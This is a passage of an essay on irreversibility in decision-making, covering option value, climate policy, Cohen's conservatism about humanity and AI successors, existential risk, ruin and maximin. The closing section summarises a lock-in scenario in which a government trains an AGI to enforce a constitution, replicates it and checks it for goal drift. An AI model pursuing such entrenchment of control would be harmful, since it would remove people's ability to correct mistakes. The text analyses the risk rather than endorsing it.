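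The premium can also count against protecting nature, because spending on pollution control is usually a sunk cost too. Viscusi (1988), in *Irreversible environmental investments with uncertain benefit levels*, found that when environmental spending is irreversible, policies should generally be smaller than those a short-sighted planner would adopt. But a government may do better to start with a larger policy if its benefits are rising over time or if enlarging it later would cost a lot. The premium goes to whichever option leaves the more valuable choices open, which may mean not spending on pollution control.

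Dixit and Pindyck also measured the option differently, which has caused some confusion. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, sorted out the two measures. In his terms, the owner of the forest should develop now only if

net present value > quasi-option value + simple option value

The net present value compares developing now with never developing. The simple option value is the value of being able to develop later even if nobody learns anything in the meantime. In the forest example, the net present value is 5 and the quasi-option value is 20. The simple option value is zero because an owner who had learned nothing would not develop later. Since 5 is less than 20, the owner should wait.

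The Dixit-Pindyck value of the same forest is 15, which is how much better off the owner is for being able to wait. The owner can get at most 20 with the option to wait, and at most 5 if the choice is between now and never. The OECD manual's preferred formula also gives 15, although the manual calls the result quasi-option value. The 20 is also correct as a measure of what learning adds for an owner who has already decided to preserve the forest.

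Traeger also gives an example in which waiting can be a mistake. A project costs 1 and later returns either 4 or nothing, at even odds, so starting it now is worth 1. An owner who waits will spend the money only if the return is 4, which gives an average of 1.5, but one period later. Starting now is better if the owner values a payoff one period away at less than two-thirds of the same payoff today. The quasi-option value is still positive in that case, but it is too small to make up for the delay.

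### When more learning favours commitment

The owner of the forest could only develop all of it or none of it. Many real choices are about how much to do, and in those cases the prospect of learning more does not necessarily favour doing less. Larry Epstein gave the standard analysis in 1980. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher restate it in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (2002), then dispute his interpretation of it.

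Suppose a firm chooses an amount *x* now and makes another choice after some news. Let *J*(*x*, *b*) be the best later result it can expect, given *x* and its beliefs *b* after the news. Epstein looked at the slope of *J* with respect to *x*, which is how much one more unit of *x* today would add to the later result. Better information never raises the best *x* if this slope is a concave function of the firm's beliefs, and never lowers it if the slope is convex.

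The reason is that better information spreads beliefs out. A firm that will learn little expects to keep thinking that prices will be middling, while one that will learn a lot expects to become fairly sure either that they are high or that they are low. If the value of one more unit of *x* is a concave function of the firm's beliefs, its average over two spread-out beliefs is lower than its value at the belief in the middle. The extra unit is then worth less, on average, to the firm that expects to learn more, so that firm buys less of *x*. If the function is convex, that firm buys more.

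Epstein's own example was a firm that buys machines now and hires workers once it knows the price of its product. It cannot buy or sell machines later. A firm that expects to learn about prices should buy fewer machines today if workers can readily replace them, and more if they can't. In the second case, workers are presumably of little use without machines, so the firm must already have the machines if it wants to expand when prices are high. The permanent purchase then makes the firm better able to respond to the price it learns.

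That limits the slogan "when in doubt, keep your options open". Epstein went further and argued that the irreversibility effect fails whenever today's choice directly changes later benefits as well as limiting later choices. Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich (2000) tied the effect to people's attitudes to risk. In some of their models, it depended on whether a person's "prudence", roughly the tendency to save more when the future becomes riskier, was more than twice as strong as their dislike of risk.

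Narain and colleagues replied that these results had made the effect look rarer than it is. They said Gollier's group had treated its condition as necessary when it was only sufficient, so the effect could still hold where the condition failed. Narain and colleagues also changed the definition of the effect. They count it as present whenever better information leaves today's choice no further from the most flexible option than it would otherwise be, and that option need not be "buy nothing". On this definition, the effect also holds in Epstein's machine example. They admitted that it fails in two other cases, which they considered rather special and probably unimportant in practice.

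The logical point about sufficient conditions seems right. The new definition achieves less, because adopting it partly concedes what Epstein had noticed. If the most flexible position can be a large permanent purchase, then a preference for flexibility is no longer a reason to hold back. People would have to work out which choice leaves them best placed to use what they learn later, and they couldn't do that just by asking which choices are irreversible.

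### Counting the premium twice

A different worry is that someone who calculates correctly doesn't need to add a premium for irreversibility. In the forest table, waiting came out ahead, 20 to 5, without any such premium. The calculation already accounted for the permanence of development by including the −45 that the owner could not undo.

Adding a further premium for irreversibility to the value of waiting would be a mistake, and it can lead to the worse choice. If the gain from developing the forest now is 40 instead of 15, developing is worth 30 and waiting is still worth 20, so the owner should develop. An owner who remembered that irreversible steps deserve a premium of 20, and added it to the value of waiting, would compare 40 with 30, wait, and lose 10.

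The OECD manual quotes the economist Myrick Freeman and his co-authors, who describe quasi-option value as the gain from using a better method of deciding. They say it is not one of the values that people attach to a forest, such as the value of its timber or scenery. Someone who already knows how to make the best sequence of decisions has no reason to calculate it.

The point is correct, and it implies that the premium corrects for the shortcut of comparing expected results as if everyone had to decide today once and for all. According to the OECD manual, most cost-benefit studies do this. An official who takes the shortcut should add the premium, but one who draws the whole decision tree should not, because the tree already includes what the premium adds. Either way, a permanent step is still worth less than an otherwise identical step that people could take back.

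The town with the two lakes is in the same position. If it used the shortcut to reach its figure of £10 million, and may still learn how much a clean lake matters, it should add something for the lake that nobody could clean up. If its officials had already worked through what the town could do after each possible discovery, their figure should already include the extra £2 million.

### Climate policy

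Climate change is a hard case for this account because waiting causes lasting damage and acting incurs sunk costs, and both losses are irreversible. Richard Posner argued for early cuts because greenhouse gases accumulate, so even a falling rate of emissions adds to the stock. Sunstein observed that Posner was not using the idea of an option in the economists' technical sense.

How much this matters depends on what late action could still achieve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cutting emissions costs 30 whenever a government does it. There is an even chance that warming would be severe and cause damage of 100, and otherwise it would do no harm. Early cuts would prevent all the damage. If the government waited, it would find out whether it needed the cuts before making them, but a fraction *f* of the damage would still occur even with late cuts.

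Acting now costs 30 for certain. A government that waits has an even chance of paying nothing or of paying 30 and also suffering damage of 100*f*, where *f* is the fraction of the damage that delay would make impossible to prevent. Its average loss is 15 + 50*f*, which equals 30 when *f* is 0.3. The government should therefore act now if *f* is above 0.3 and wait if it is below. Both sides of the dispute can accept this calculation and still disagree about *f*.

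Economists used larger models to study whether a government that expects to learn more should cut emissions by more or by less today than one that expects to learn nothing. Several of the early models implied smaller cuts. Charles Kolstad (1996) included both irreversibilities and found that the money sunk in pollution control generally mattered more than the persistence of the gases. The prospect of learning was therefore a reason for somewhat less control now.

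Although the gases last for centuries, past emissions in models like Kolstad's restrict a later government's choices only if it would respond to bad news by taking gases back out of the air, which the models do not allow. If its best response is to cut future emissions more sharply, it can still do that. The earlier emissions have done harm, but they have not removed the choice it now wants to make. The owner's lost 15 and lost forest differ in the same way.

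Alistair Ulph and David Ulph (1997) showed that even a simple model of global warming does not satisfy Epstein's condition, so one cannot assume that learning favours deeper cuts. Robert Pindyck (2000) weighed the sunk cost of a policy against the lasting damage it would avoid, and found that greater uncertainty tended to raise the expected benefits needed to justify adopting the policy. William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer (2000), whom Sunstein cites, calculated that delaying emission cuts by ten years would cost very little.

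These findings count against Posner's confidence that irreversibility favours early action, but they don't show that the idea is empty. The modellers got their results by using the economists' account, which would have favoured early action if the numbers had been different. Their models mostly assumed that damage rises smoothly with temperature. If warming instead pushed an ice sheet past the point where cutting emissions helped, a government that then received bad news would already have lost its best response.

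The reassessment by Narain and colleagues weakens part of the case against early cuts. If Epstein's condition is sufficient but not necessary, a climate model that does not meet it may still favour deeper cuts when people expect to learn. But this does not establish Posner's conclusion, because Kolstad's and Pindyck's results came largely from the size of the sunk costs. To overturn those results, someone would have to argue that the equipment is cheaper or easier to put to other uses than Kolstad and Pindyck assumed, or that late cuts would prevent less of the damage than they assumed.

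## Irreversibility as the loss of something unique

In the economists' model, the owner minds losing the forest only because the loss removes a later choice. An owner who knew for certain that the developed land would be worth slightly more than the forest would have no reason to hesitate. Many people who call extinction irreversible would still hesitate to let tigers die out for a slightly larger benefit, because they care about the tigers themselves rather than the chance to decide about them later.

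Their concern fits Sunstein's second meaning of "irreversible", which he draws from environmental ethics. In this sense, a loss is irreversible when something with no real substitute is permanently gone.

### Goods without a common scale

Sunstein calls such goods incommensurable, meaning that they cannot be measured on the same scale as other goods. He cites three philosophers for the idea, and they stress different things.

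Elizabeth Anderson argues that people value things in different ways, not only to different degrees. They love a child, respect a stranger and use a car. Someone who treated all three as different amounts of the same thing would misunderstand what loving a child involves.

Joseph Raz gives a more exact definition, on which two options are incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good either. Suppose someone can't rank a career in nursing above or below a career in music. If the two were exactly equal, an extra £100 a year for nurses would settle the matter. For most people it wouldn't, which suggests that the careers were not equal to begin with. (The test isn't conclusive, because someone who simply didn't know which career was better might ignore the £100 too.)

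Martha Nussbaum examines the opposite view in Plato's *Symposium*, where Diotima teaches that one person's beauty is the same as another's. A lover who believed this would have little reason to grieve over one beautiful person while plenty of others remained.

Sunstein's own argument is closest to Anderson's. He says that people do not value a species, a beach or a friendship the way they value money, and that anyone who saw these things as equivalent to certain sums would have a very odd understanding of them.

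Being irreplaceable does not make such goods infinitely valuable. Sunstein points out that people will pay only so much to protect a beach, and that they take some precautions for their children but not others. A mother who drives her son to a party accepts a small risk of losing him for the sake of an afternoon's fun, but this does not mean she thinks he could be replaced.

### Restored rivers and faked nature

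Sunstein uses an example from the political theorist Robert Goodin to answer an engineer who might say that many supposedly unique things have substitutes. People may value a wild river for its origins and history, and an artificial watercourse would not replace it for them, however well it carried water or pleased canoeists. Fisher and Krutilla worried about services that no technology could supply, but Goodin's point would hold even if technology could supply them all.

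The philosopher Robert Elliot made a similar argument in "Faking Nature". According to Light's (1998) summary in *Restoration of Art and Restoration of Nature*, Elliot compared ecological restoration to art forgery. He argued that restored nature lacks the value of the nature it replaces, just as a copy of a painting lacks the value of the original. If Elliot is right, a mining company that promises to put a landscape back afterwards cannot keep that promise, even if no visitor ever notices the difference.

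Light rejects the comparison with forgery. He argues that Elliot's paper gives grounds for judging malicious restorations separately from other kinds. That seems right, since promising restoration as an excuse to mine a dune is very different from volunteers replanting a wood that someone else cut down. The volunteers also don't set out to deceive people, as a forger does.

But even without the forgery, the argument holds if two things can look alike and do the same job yet differ in value because of where they came from. Most people already accept this about wedding rings. The argument does not show how large this difference in value is. Goodin's view may also rest on the idea that natural processes are valuable just because they are natural, which Sunstein acknowledges many people will find implausible.

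If origins matter, whether people can reverse a loss depends on more than how closely the result resembles what was there before. A river is still the same river after a town cleans the sewage out of it, but a perfect copy dug in the next valley would be a different river. In his 2018 paper, Sunstein accordingly counts a loss as irreparable when nothing can restore the earlier state, or when something can be done but "it is not enough".

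### Cohen's bias towards what exists

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) turned this thought into a general principle. In *Rescuing conservatism*, he defended a bias towards keeping what is valuable even when something more valuable could replace it. Cohen was a Marxist, and his conservatism concerned valuable things, not party politics.

Suppose a museum could make a slightly better statue, but only by melting down a fine one. Someone who cares only about the total amount of beauty should melt it down. Cohen thought this person would be treating the old statue as a mere container for beauty, when the statue itself deserved to be cherished. He used "particular value" for the value a thing has as the particular valuable thing it is, and "personal value" for the value a thing has because of its relation to someone, such as a wedding dress's value to the woman who wore it.

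Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, note that Cohen thought a large enough gain could override the bias, and that justice always did. Even then, people should regret what they have given up.

Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, identifies a gap in Cohen's argument. Nebel agrees that people should care about valuable things and not just about the value in them, but it doesn't follow that they should refuse a replacement. If someone who treasures a dress because Princess Diana wore it loses it but gains another of her dresses, it isn't obvious that they have more to regret than someone who swapped one merely useful object for another.

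An object's history may explain some of the cases better than the fact that it exists. Pugh and colleagues imagine that Michelangelo carved his *David* from a unique material and could make an even better *Eve* only by destroying the *David*. Most people would keep the *David*. But if he had just finished the *Eve* and wanted to turn it into something better still, the case for stopping him would be much weaker, even though the *Eve* would already exist too. Sass, in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that people who judge acts by their results can accept many of Cohen's examples by counting historical significance as a source of value. The *David* may then be worth more than its replacement, which would justify keeping it without any bias toward what already exists. Sass grants that there may still seem to be a stronger reason to preserve historic things than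 to promote their value.

### Humanity and its successors

Cohen extended the idea to human beings. Asked to imagine a genetic change that eliminated envy, he said he would not want to remove all our bad features, partly because they help make us the creatures we cherish. Pugh and colleagues quote his two reasons for preserving human beings as they are: they have a certain form of value, and "they are us".

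Other philosophers apply similar reasoning to extinction. Frick (2020), in *On the survival of humanity*, considers the view that people should sustain humanity because it is valuable for its own sake (has "final value"), not because more happy lives would follow. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, cites Cohen and Frick for the position that humanity is something to conserve.

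These works are about enhancement and extinction, so applying Cohen's principle to AI successors is an inference, though a fairly direct one. If there is reason to keep a fine statue when a somewhat better one could replace it, and humanity is valuable in the same way, then there is reason to keep humanity when somewhat better successors could replace it. An internet essay, *Why I am not a successionist*, reaches a similar conclusion from personal attachment. The writer would not sterilise or kill family members to replace them with smarter, kinder and happier people, and opposes AI succession out of the same preference for one's own kind. This attachment is an example of what Cohen calls personal value, which is more directly open to the charge of speciesism than particular value is.

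The inference depends on what "humanity" is. Pugh and colleagues object that particular people exist but an abstract humanity does not, and that future people do not yet exist to be conserved. This objection matters most if succession happens because people stop having children. Nobody would destroy an existing person in that case, so Cohen's principle would apply only if humanity as a whole also exists.

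One of Cohen's favourite examples of something worth conserving was All Souls College in Oxford, which has outlived all its early members. He wanted the college to keep its identity, but he accepted that it would change in some ways. Pugh and colleagues suggest that installing plumbing and electricity was consistent with that identity, while building a glass tower in the main quad would not be. Humanity could similarly persist through great changes. *‘Humanity’*, an essay on what the word refers to, discusses a case of Frick's in which each human generation starts from scratch, with no knowledge that an earlier one existed. Frick says that the species would survive but that much of what we mean by humanity would be lost. If so, AI systems that carried on human languages, arts and sciences might preserve part of what was worth conserving, even after the last human had died.

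Nebel's alternative to Cohen's principle protects living people more firmly. He argues that when something is worth caring about for its own sake, there is reason to preserve it if preserving it is good for it. Living people can gain from living longer. Many philosophers hold that being created does not make anyone better off, so possible successors have no matching claim to be created. On this view, killing people to make room for better beings is wrong because of the harm to the people killed. Whether the view also counts against a peaceful end to humanity depends on whether humanity has a good of its own, apart from the good of each person. The same principle would protect AI successors once they existed, if they were worth caring about for their own sakes.

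Cohen's bias is also weakest against the people most eager for succession, because they tend to expect successors far better than humans. A series of small improvements causes trouble too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone accepts a replacement only if it is at least 10% more valuable. If each successor is 5% better than the one it replaces, this person refuses the first and stays with the original. Yet the same person would accept the fiftieth if it were offered directly, since it would be worth more than eleven times as much as the original. A fixed margin therefore resists gradual replacement more than sudden replacement, whereas Pugh and colleagues think that slow changes, such as the long rise in IQ scores, usually seem less threatening than sudden ones. A defender of the bias could judge the whole series at once, but would then have to say how much improvement is enough.

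### Unique afternoons and unique rocks

The ubiquity objection also applies to uniqueness. Every afternoon and every rock is unique, so if losing something unique calls for special caution, losing anything does.

The natural reply is that uniqueness matters only when the thing is valuable in itself. People value a refrigerator only for what it does, so a new one makes up for the loss. Destroying most rocks removes nothing of value. This also answers the critic who described an extinction as a temporary fall in the number of species, because that description leaves out the tigers that people valued.

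The reply needs to be more precise, though. Nebel points out that sandcastles and chalk drawings on pavements may be valuable in themselves, yet nobody has reason to preserve them for ever. A pleasant sensation is also good for its own sake, but people would happily exchange it for a slightly more pleasant one. Jones's game of tennis may have been worth playing for its own sake without giving anyone a reason to prolong it.

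Philosophers have proposed several ways to exclude such cases. Samuel Scheffler limits the reason to valuable things that people actually value, but Nebel objects that a great ecosystem would deserve protection even if nobody appreciated it. Nebel instead considers whether lasting longer would be good for the thing itself. This test gives a sensible answer about sandcastles, but it implies that sculptures and ecosystems can be better or worse off. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) holds that only one type of value warrants conservation, so a thing does not merit special favour merely because it exists.

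Any of these tests would exclude most afternoons and nearly all rocks, so uniqueness can distinguish one choice from another. The tests give different results for sculptures and ecosystems, but a living person whom others love can qualify for protection under all of them. Humanity as a whole is a harder case, for the reasons Pugh and colleagues give.

### A reason without a size

The forest owner could calculate a premium of 20, but this account gives no way to calculate a comparable number, and Sunstein admits that it is hard to put into practice. He also thinks that officials cannot avoid pricing such losses, at least implicitly. A government that spends £12 million on a lake but refuses to spend £13 million has in effect set a price. He wants officials to properly understand what they may lose when they set one, but that does not tell them which figure to choose.

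Cohen declined to specify the amount. In a draft of his essay, he wrote that philosophers like him cared more about which ingredients went into a cake than about their proportions. Harry Brighouse (2007) quoted the remark in *The Truth in Conservatism* and objected that how much one value weighs against another is also a philosophical question, and that people need an answer to it when deciding how to act. The philosopher Tom Hurka replied that philosophers often compare values in general terms but may be no better than anyone else at exact comparisons.

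An official who tries to put a number on uniqueness also risks counting the same value twice. Many people would pay to preserve a wild place even if they never went there, and Sunstein notes that American courts have told agencies to include this "existence value" when they assess damage to natural resources. If the town's estimate for its lake already includes what residents would pay because it is that particular lake, adding a premium for uniqueness would count their attachment again.

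The lack of a number matters more when both options involve unique losses. An official comparing coal with nuclear power could subtract one premium from the other, but unique losses have no assigned amounts to subtract. Sunstein warns that precautions can themselves destroy goods that money does not replace. Delaying AI succession could do this if the successors would have saved lives, because each person who died in the meantime would be as irreplaceable as anything the delay protected. People can still choose between such losses, as parents and hospitals do, but they cannot decide on uniqueness alone, because both losses are unique.

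### When there is nothing left to learn

The two accounts differ most clearly when no more information will arrive. The forest then has no quasi-option value, but Cohen's reason for keeping it is just as strong, because it doesn't depend on uncertainty about the forest's value. Similarly, someone who knew that AI successors would be somewhat better than humans would have no reason to wait for more information, but could still have a reason to keep humanity.

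The loss of something unique is an odd reason to put extra value on delay, because succession would cause that loss whether it happened this century or in ten thousand years. The loss counts against replacing humanity at all, and a better-informed decision would not make it smaller. A long reflection might establish that the successors would be better, but the people deciding would still have to ask whether they were better by enough to outweigh the loss.

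## Irreversibility as a catastrophe with no recovery

A country that loses a unique species can still regret the loss, change the law that allowed it and protect other species better. Some people think this ability to recover and correct mistakes most needs protecting. They would reserve special caution for outcomes that end it, and treat other permanent losses like any other harm.

That gives them a quick answer to the ubiquity objection. Jones will never get his afternoon back, but he can plan the next one better. But by the same reasoning, most animal extinctions and nearly all sunk investments no longer qualify for special caution either.

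### Existential catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defined an existential risk as a threat of either of two outcomes. Intelligent life that began on Earth might die out too early, or it might survive but suffer the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential to develop in a desirable way. An existential catastrophe is what happens if such a risk comes true. Bostrom describes four classes, which refer to "technological maturity", roughly the most economic and technical power that any civilisation could feasibly have. Permanence enters each class in its own way:

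- Human extinction, before humanity reaches technological maturity. Here the permanence needs no separate mention.
- Permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches maturity. A collapse of civilisation counts only if people never recover from it, or if they keep rebuilding and collapsing again.
- Flawed realisation, in which humanity reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". "Irremediably" means that nobody could feasibly put it right later. One of Bostrom's examples is a rich future run by machines that have no experiences.
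- Subsequent ruination, in which humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and something later ruins them permanently.

A war that killed half of humanity would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt. Bostrom's earlier paper *Existential risks* made the same distinction between "endurable" harms, which people can recover from or cope with, and "terminal" ones. It also applied these terms to individuals, so a life sentence in prison is terminal for the prisoner.

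In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The definition omits the word "permanent" but implies it, because if humanity could still recover and go on to a good future, its potential has not been destroyed.

Both definitions concern humanity's whole future, so a critic can say that the size of the loss explains why it deserves special caution. Much of Bostrom's argument is about size. He quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the 99% war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people lived on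 Earth throughout that time, there would be at least 10 million billion lives of normal length.

With eight billion people alive, the immediate death tolls of the two wars differ by only 80 million. The rest of the difference depends on whether the survivors recover. If they never rebuilt, the 99% war would be nearly as bad as extinction, and Bostrom would class it as permanent stagnation. So the loss is this large because it is permanent. But the critic is right that someone who has already counted those 10 million billion lives should not count the permanence of their loss as an additional harm.

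Bostrom denies that existential catastrophes are bad by definition, since he counts premature extinction as one even on theories of value that make it fairly benign. That partly answers the complaint that an enormous loss is part of the definition, but it gives no reason for caution. If everyone knew that extinction was benign, its permanence would be no reason to prevent it.

Bostrom's other argument is that people may be badly confused about what is valuable, so there is great option value in keeping the ability to recognise value and steer towards it. This argument would appeal even to someone who had no idea whether the future would be good or bad, much as permanence mattered for the diverted river when the expected harm was zero. It applies the economists' argument to all later choices at once, and to that extent the view is not a separate account of irreversibility.

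In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves discusses whether to define existential catastrophe by a loss of expected value or by a loss of potential. Suppose a world government banned all settlement of space, and could repeal the ban at any time but almost certainly never would. The expected value of the future might fall enormously while its potential stayed the same. Under the expected value definition, the ban could be an existential catastrophe without being irreversible. Anyone who thinks the possibility of recovery is what matters will prefer to define the term by potential, but that definition would not count the ban as an existential catastrophe, even if it caused an enormous loss of expected value.

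### Ruin

Ruin adds a further concern to the economists' account, because small risks of it build up. An absorbing state is a condition that, once entered, is never left. A gambler who loses everything is in one because he has nothing left to bet. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) base their whole case for precaution on such outcomes, which they call ruin.

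If each round of an activity has a 1% chance of ruin, the chance of surviving *n* rounds is 0.99ⁿ, which is 37% for 100 rounds and under 1% for 500. Taleb and colleagues use the example of a one-in-ten-thousand risk, which reaches a 50% chance of ruin after about 7,000 rounds. Even a very small risk eventually makes ruin almost certain if it stays constant and people keep taking it.

Recoverable losses don't build up in this way. Suppose two towns each have a 1% chance every year of a flood that destroys that year's harvest. The first town's fields recover by the following spring, but in the second town the flood also carries away the soil, and nothing grows there again. Although both towns lose one harvest in the year of the flood, over 500 years the first can expect 495 harvests and the second about 98.

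Soil is worth more than a harvest, so the difference is one of size, as the critic will say. But an official who looked only at what a flood would destroy that year would rate the two risks as equal. Taleb and colleagues think people make this mistake whenever they defend a small risk of ruin as a "one-off". If that reasoning justifies the risk today, it will also justify another one tomorrow.

They conclude that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if ruin were inevitable. That goes too far, because it assumes that the risk keeps coming back at much the same level. If the risk starts at 1% and halves each time, the total chance of ruin stays below 2% however long people go on. A 1% risk that people take only once also remains 1%. Anyone who uses the ruin argument against a particular step therefore has to show that the step belongs to a series.

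Taleb and colleagues also argue that the harm of ruin is infinite, because they add up destruction over all the time it lasts, and ruin lasts for ever. Any probability of infinite harm, however tiny, then outweighs every finite benefit. But this makes a one-in-a-million chance of ruin exactly as bad as an even chance, since both come to infinity. An official with no perfectly safe option would have no basis for preferring a safer one, which would bring back the paralysis Taleb and colleagues wanted to avoid. They also say that gains are necessarily finite, although by their own measure a gain that lasted for ever would be infinite too. The argument about repeated risks does not depend on either claim, and it works just as well if the loss is finite and very large.

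The paper is more careful about where precaution applies. Crossing the road does not trigger it, because one pedestrian's death doesn't spread to everybody else. Small amounts of nuclear power don't trigger it either, because the damage from an accident would be local. Officials can weigh the costs and benefits as usual, even though some of the waste stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. Under the Rio clause, by contrast, irreversible damage is enough to trigger precaution. The paper does apply the principle to genetically modified crops, because they spread and crossbreed with wild plants across the world. Its case against them relies more on the claim that nobody can rule out global ruin than on a known way modified corn could cause it.

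### The risk of standing still

The ruin calculation also applies to doing nothing. The economic model in the Stern Review (2006), a British government report on climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year. As Bostrom notes, that amounts to 9.5% over a century. Over a thousand years it leaves a 37% chance of survival, the same as 100 rounds at 1%. Nobody knows the true annual figure, but unless it is zero or falls quickly, a society that refuses every new risk is still exposed to ruin.

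Taleb and colleagues offer a partial answer. They argue that nature has gone through trillions of variations over three billion years without ending life, so people can treat the ordinary risks of leaving it alone as practically zero. Sunstein objected that supporters of precaution falsely believe nature is benign, but Taleb and colleagues reply that only its track record matters. Where a threat of ruin already exists, they would usually remove its cause rather than add a new protection, which might create its own dangers.

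Life's long survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because nobody would be here to observe it if life had ended. Bostrom mentions this problem, though he agrees that natural risks are probably very small over a century. He worries mainly about dangers that people have created and have no record of surviving. Nuclear weapons have existed only since 1945, so three billion years of natural history provide almost no evidence of how long a world can last with them. Removing the threat would be the right response on Taleb's own principles, but a country does not remove it merely by declining to build anything new.

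Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. If the pilot burns just enough fuel to hover, the rocket can stay aloft for a while, but it will crash when the fuel runs out. The best course may be to burn fuel faster and reach space, where the rocket can travel safely for a very long time. The comparison assumes that a safe destination exists and that people can reach it, which opponents of a risky technology often dispute.

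How long it is safe to delay a new technology depends on how much risk the delay removes and how much it adds. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the technology has a 5% chance of causing ruin if people introduce it today, but only 2% if they study it first. Suppose also that once it is in place it will end the background risk of 0.1% a year. Waiting then gives humanity a better chance of survival if the study takes less than about 31 years. If the technology would not affect the background risk, people would face that risk either way, and the study would improve their chances however long it took.

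Caution can also last too long. If a stable world regime blocks further technological change forever, Bostrom counts that as permanent stagnation. He also thinks that permanently ruling out any transformation of human nature might itself be an existential catastrophe.

### Planning for the worst case

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein puts a Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle alongside his principle about irreversible harm. Under it, special precautions against the worst case make sense when catastrophe is possible. He gives two reasons. The first is that people fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. For example, a one-in-100,000 chance of killing a billion people amounts to 10,000 expected deaths, and an official who dismisses it as remote has miscalculated. The second is that officials sometimes face uncertainty, in which they cannot assign probabilities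 to the outcomes at all.

Neither reason involves permanence, so Sunstein's catastrophe principle requires great harm but not irreversibility. A pandemic that killed 100 million people would be a catastrophe even if every country recovered within ten years, while the loss of a small, unique forest is permanent but not catastrophic. Sunstein also warns that eliminating the worst case sometimes causes far more serious problems than it solves.

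The legal scholar Daniel Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, notes that Sunstein offered several versions of this principle, some stricter than others. Farber also explains that we often lack usable probabilities for catastrophes because extreme events are rare, which leaves little data for estimating how quickly they become less likely as they get bigger. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that even if extreme disasters are very unlikely, people who must estimate the odds from limited evidence may need to act as if such disasters were considerably more likely.

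Farber's own rule for such cases is a weighted average of the worst and best outcomes that are plausible enough to consider:

Value of an option = α × worst case + (1 − α) × best case

In Farber's rule, the weight α runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for a more pessimistic decision-maker. If one model predicts $10 billion of harm and another predicts $1 billion, an official who sets α at 0.7 should treat the harm as $7.3 billion. This example leaves out the spread of outcomes within each model. The rule also guards against missing the best case, which most versions of precaution ignore. It accounts for permanence only through the size of the harm.

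When α is 1, only the worst case counts, and the rule becomes maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. Maximin is hard to accept as a general rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of one option that yields either 7 or 6 and another that yields either 15 or 5. Maximin requires choosing the first, even if the second has a 99% chance of yielding 15.

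The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) therefore defended maximin only under certain conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls. As the encyclopedia reports them, they are:

1. People cannot know how likely the outcomes are, or can know it only very insecurely.
2. They care relatively little about what they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
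4. The outcomes are realistic, so only credible threats count.

Irreversibility is not one of the conditions for applying Gardiner's rule. It may be why an outcome is unacceptable, but a permanent loss that people could live with would fail the third condition, and one with known odds would fail the first. The second condition, that people care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, is probably the hardest to meet. Someone who expects a new technology to cure most diseases cares a great deal about those gains, so the rule does not apply to them. Jonathan Aldred interprets this condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them.

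The rule also depends on the cautious option having an acceptable worst case, which it lacks if standing still could credibly end in nuclear war. Bostrom rejects maximin for a related reason. Nobody can reduce the chance of extinction to zero, so extinction is the worst case whatever people do. Under maximin, people should then do whatever they would enjoy most if the world were about to end, which he thinks would mean partying.

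Bostrom's own rule, which he calls "maxipok", is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offers it as a rule of thumb for people acting out of concern for humanity as a whole. Because it compares probabilities, it can guide a choice even when every option carries some risk of ruin. But it needs at least rough estimates of those probabilities, which Gardiner's rule was designed to do without.

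### Lock-in

Humanity might also survive but lose the ability to correct its mistakes. Lock-in happens when a state of affairs, such as a set of values or a ruling group, becomes fixed for a very long time. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define a feature of the world as locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have any real chance afterwards.

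William MacAskill uses their definition in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought. He points out that it has no sharp boundary, because nobody has said how much uncertainty is "notable". He still prefers it to defining lock-in as a state that nobody can leave, because a ruling group might be able to change its society but never want to, like the world government with its ban on settling space. Lock-in therefore doesn't have to be an absorbing state, although the people living under it may not notice the difference.

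Rulers have always died, and their heirs have had ideas of their own. The main argument for lock-in is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can, would remove this obstacle. MacAskill summarises how a dominant government could use it to make a constitution permanent:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal.
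2. It gives that AGI the power to enforce the constitution, for instance by making every military and police robot obey it.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
4. It reloads the original from time to time to check that later versions haven't drifted from their goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. He also describes other ways people could control the distant future. Rulers might live indefinitely, as digital copies or through medicine. They might design the next generation to share their values, so they would not need to spy on anyone. People might also alter their own minds so that no evidence could change a favourite belief.

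Rulers would also face fewer surprises. Once scientists had discovered nearly everything, new inventions would no longer upset the balance of power. A world government would have no foreign rivals. If defending a star system were much easier than attacking one, whoever settled it first might keep it indefinitely.

The argument has a large gap at its first step, since a government that couldn't reliably give an AGI the goal it wanted would not get its permanent constitution. *Weak point in most important century lock in*, a self-critique of the earlier "most important century" essays, goes further, listing lock-in among the weakest points of the series and describing its main discussion as "pretty hand-wavy". That discussion drew on some informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in*, which Riedel later co-wrote, makes the case in much more detail, though it is still about machines that nobody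 has built.

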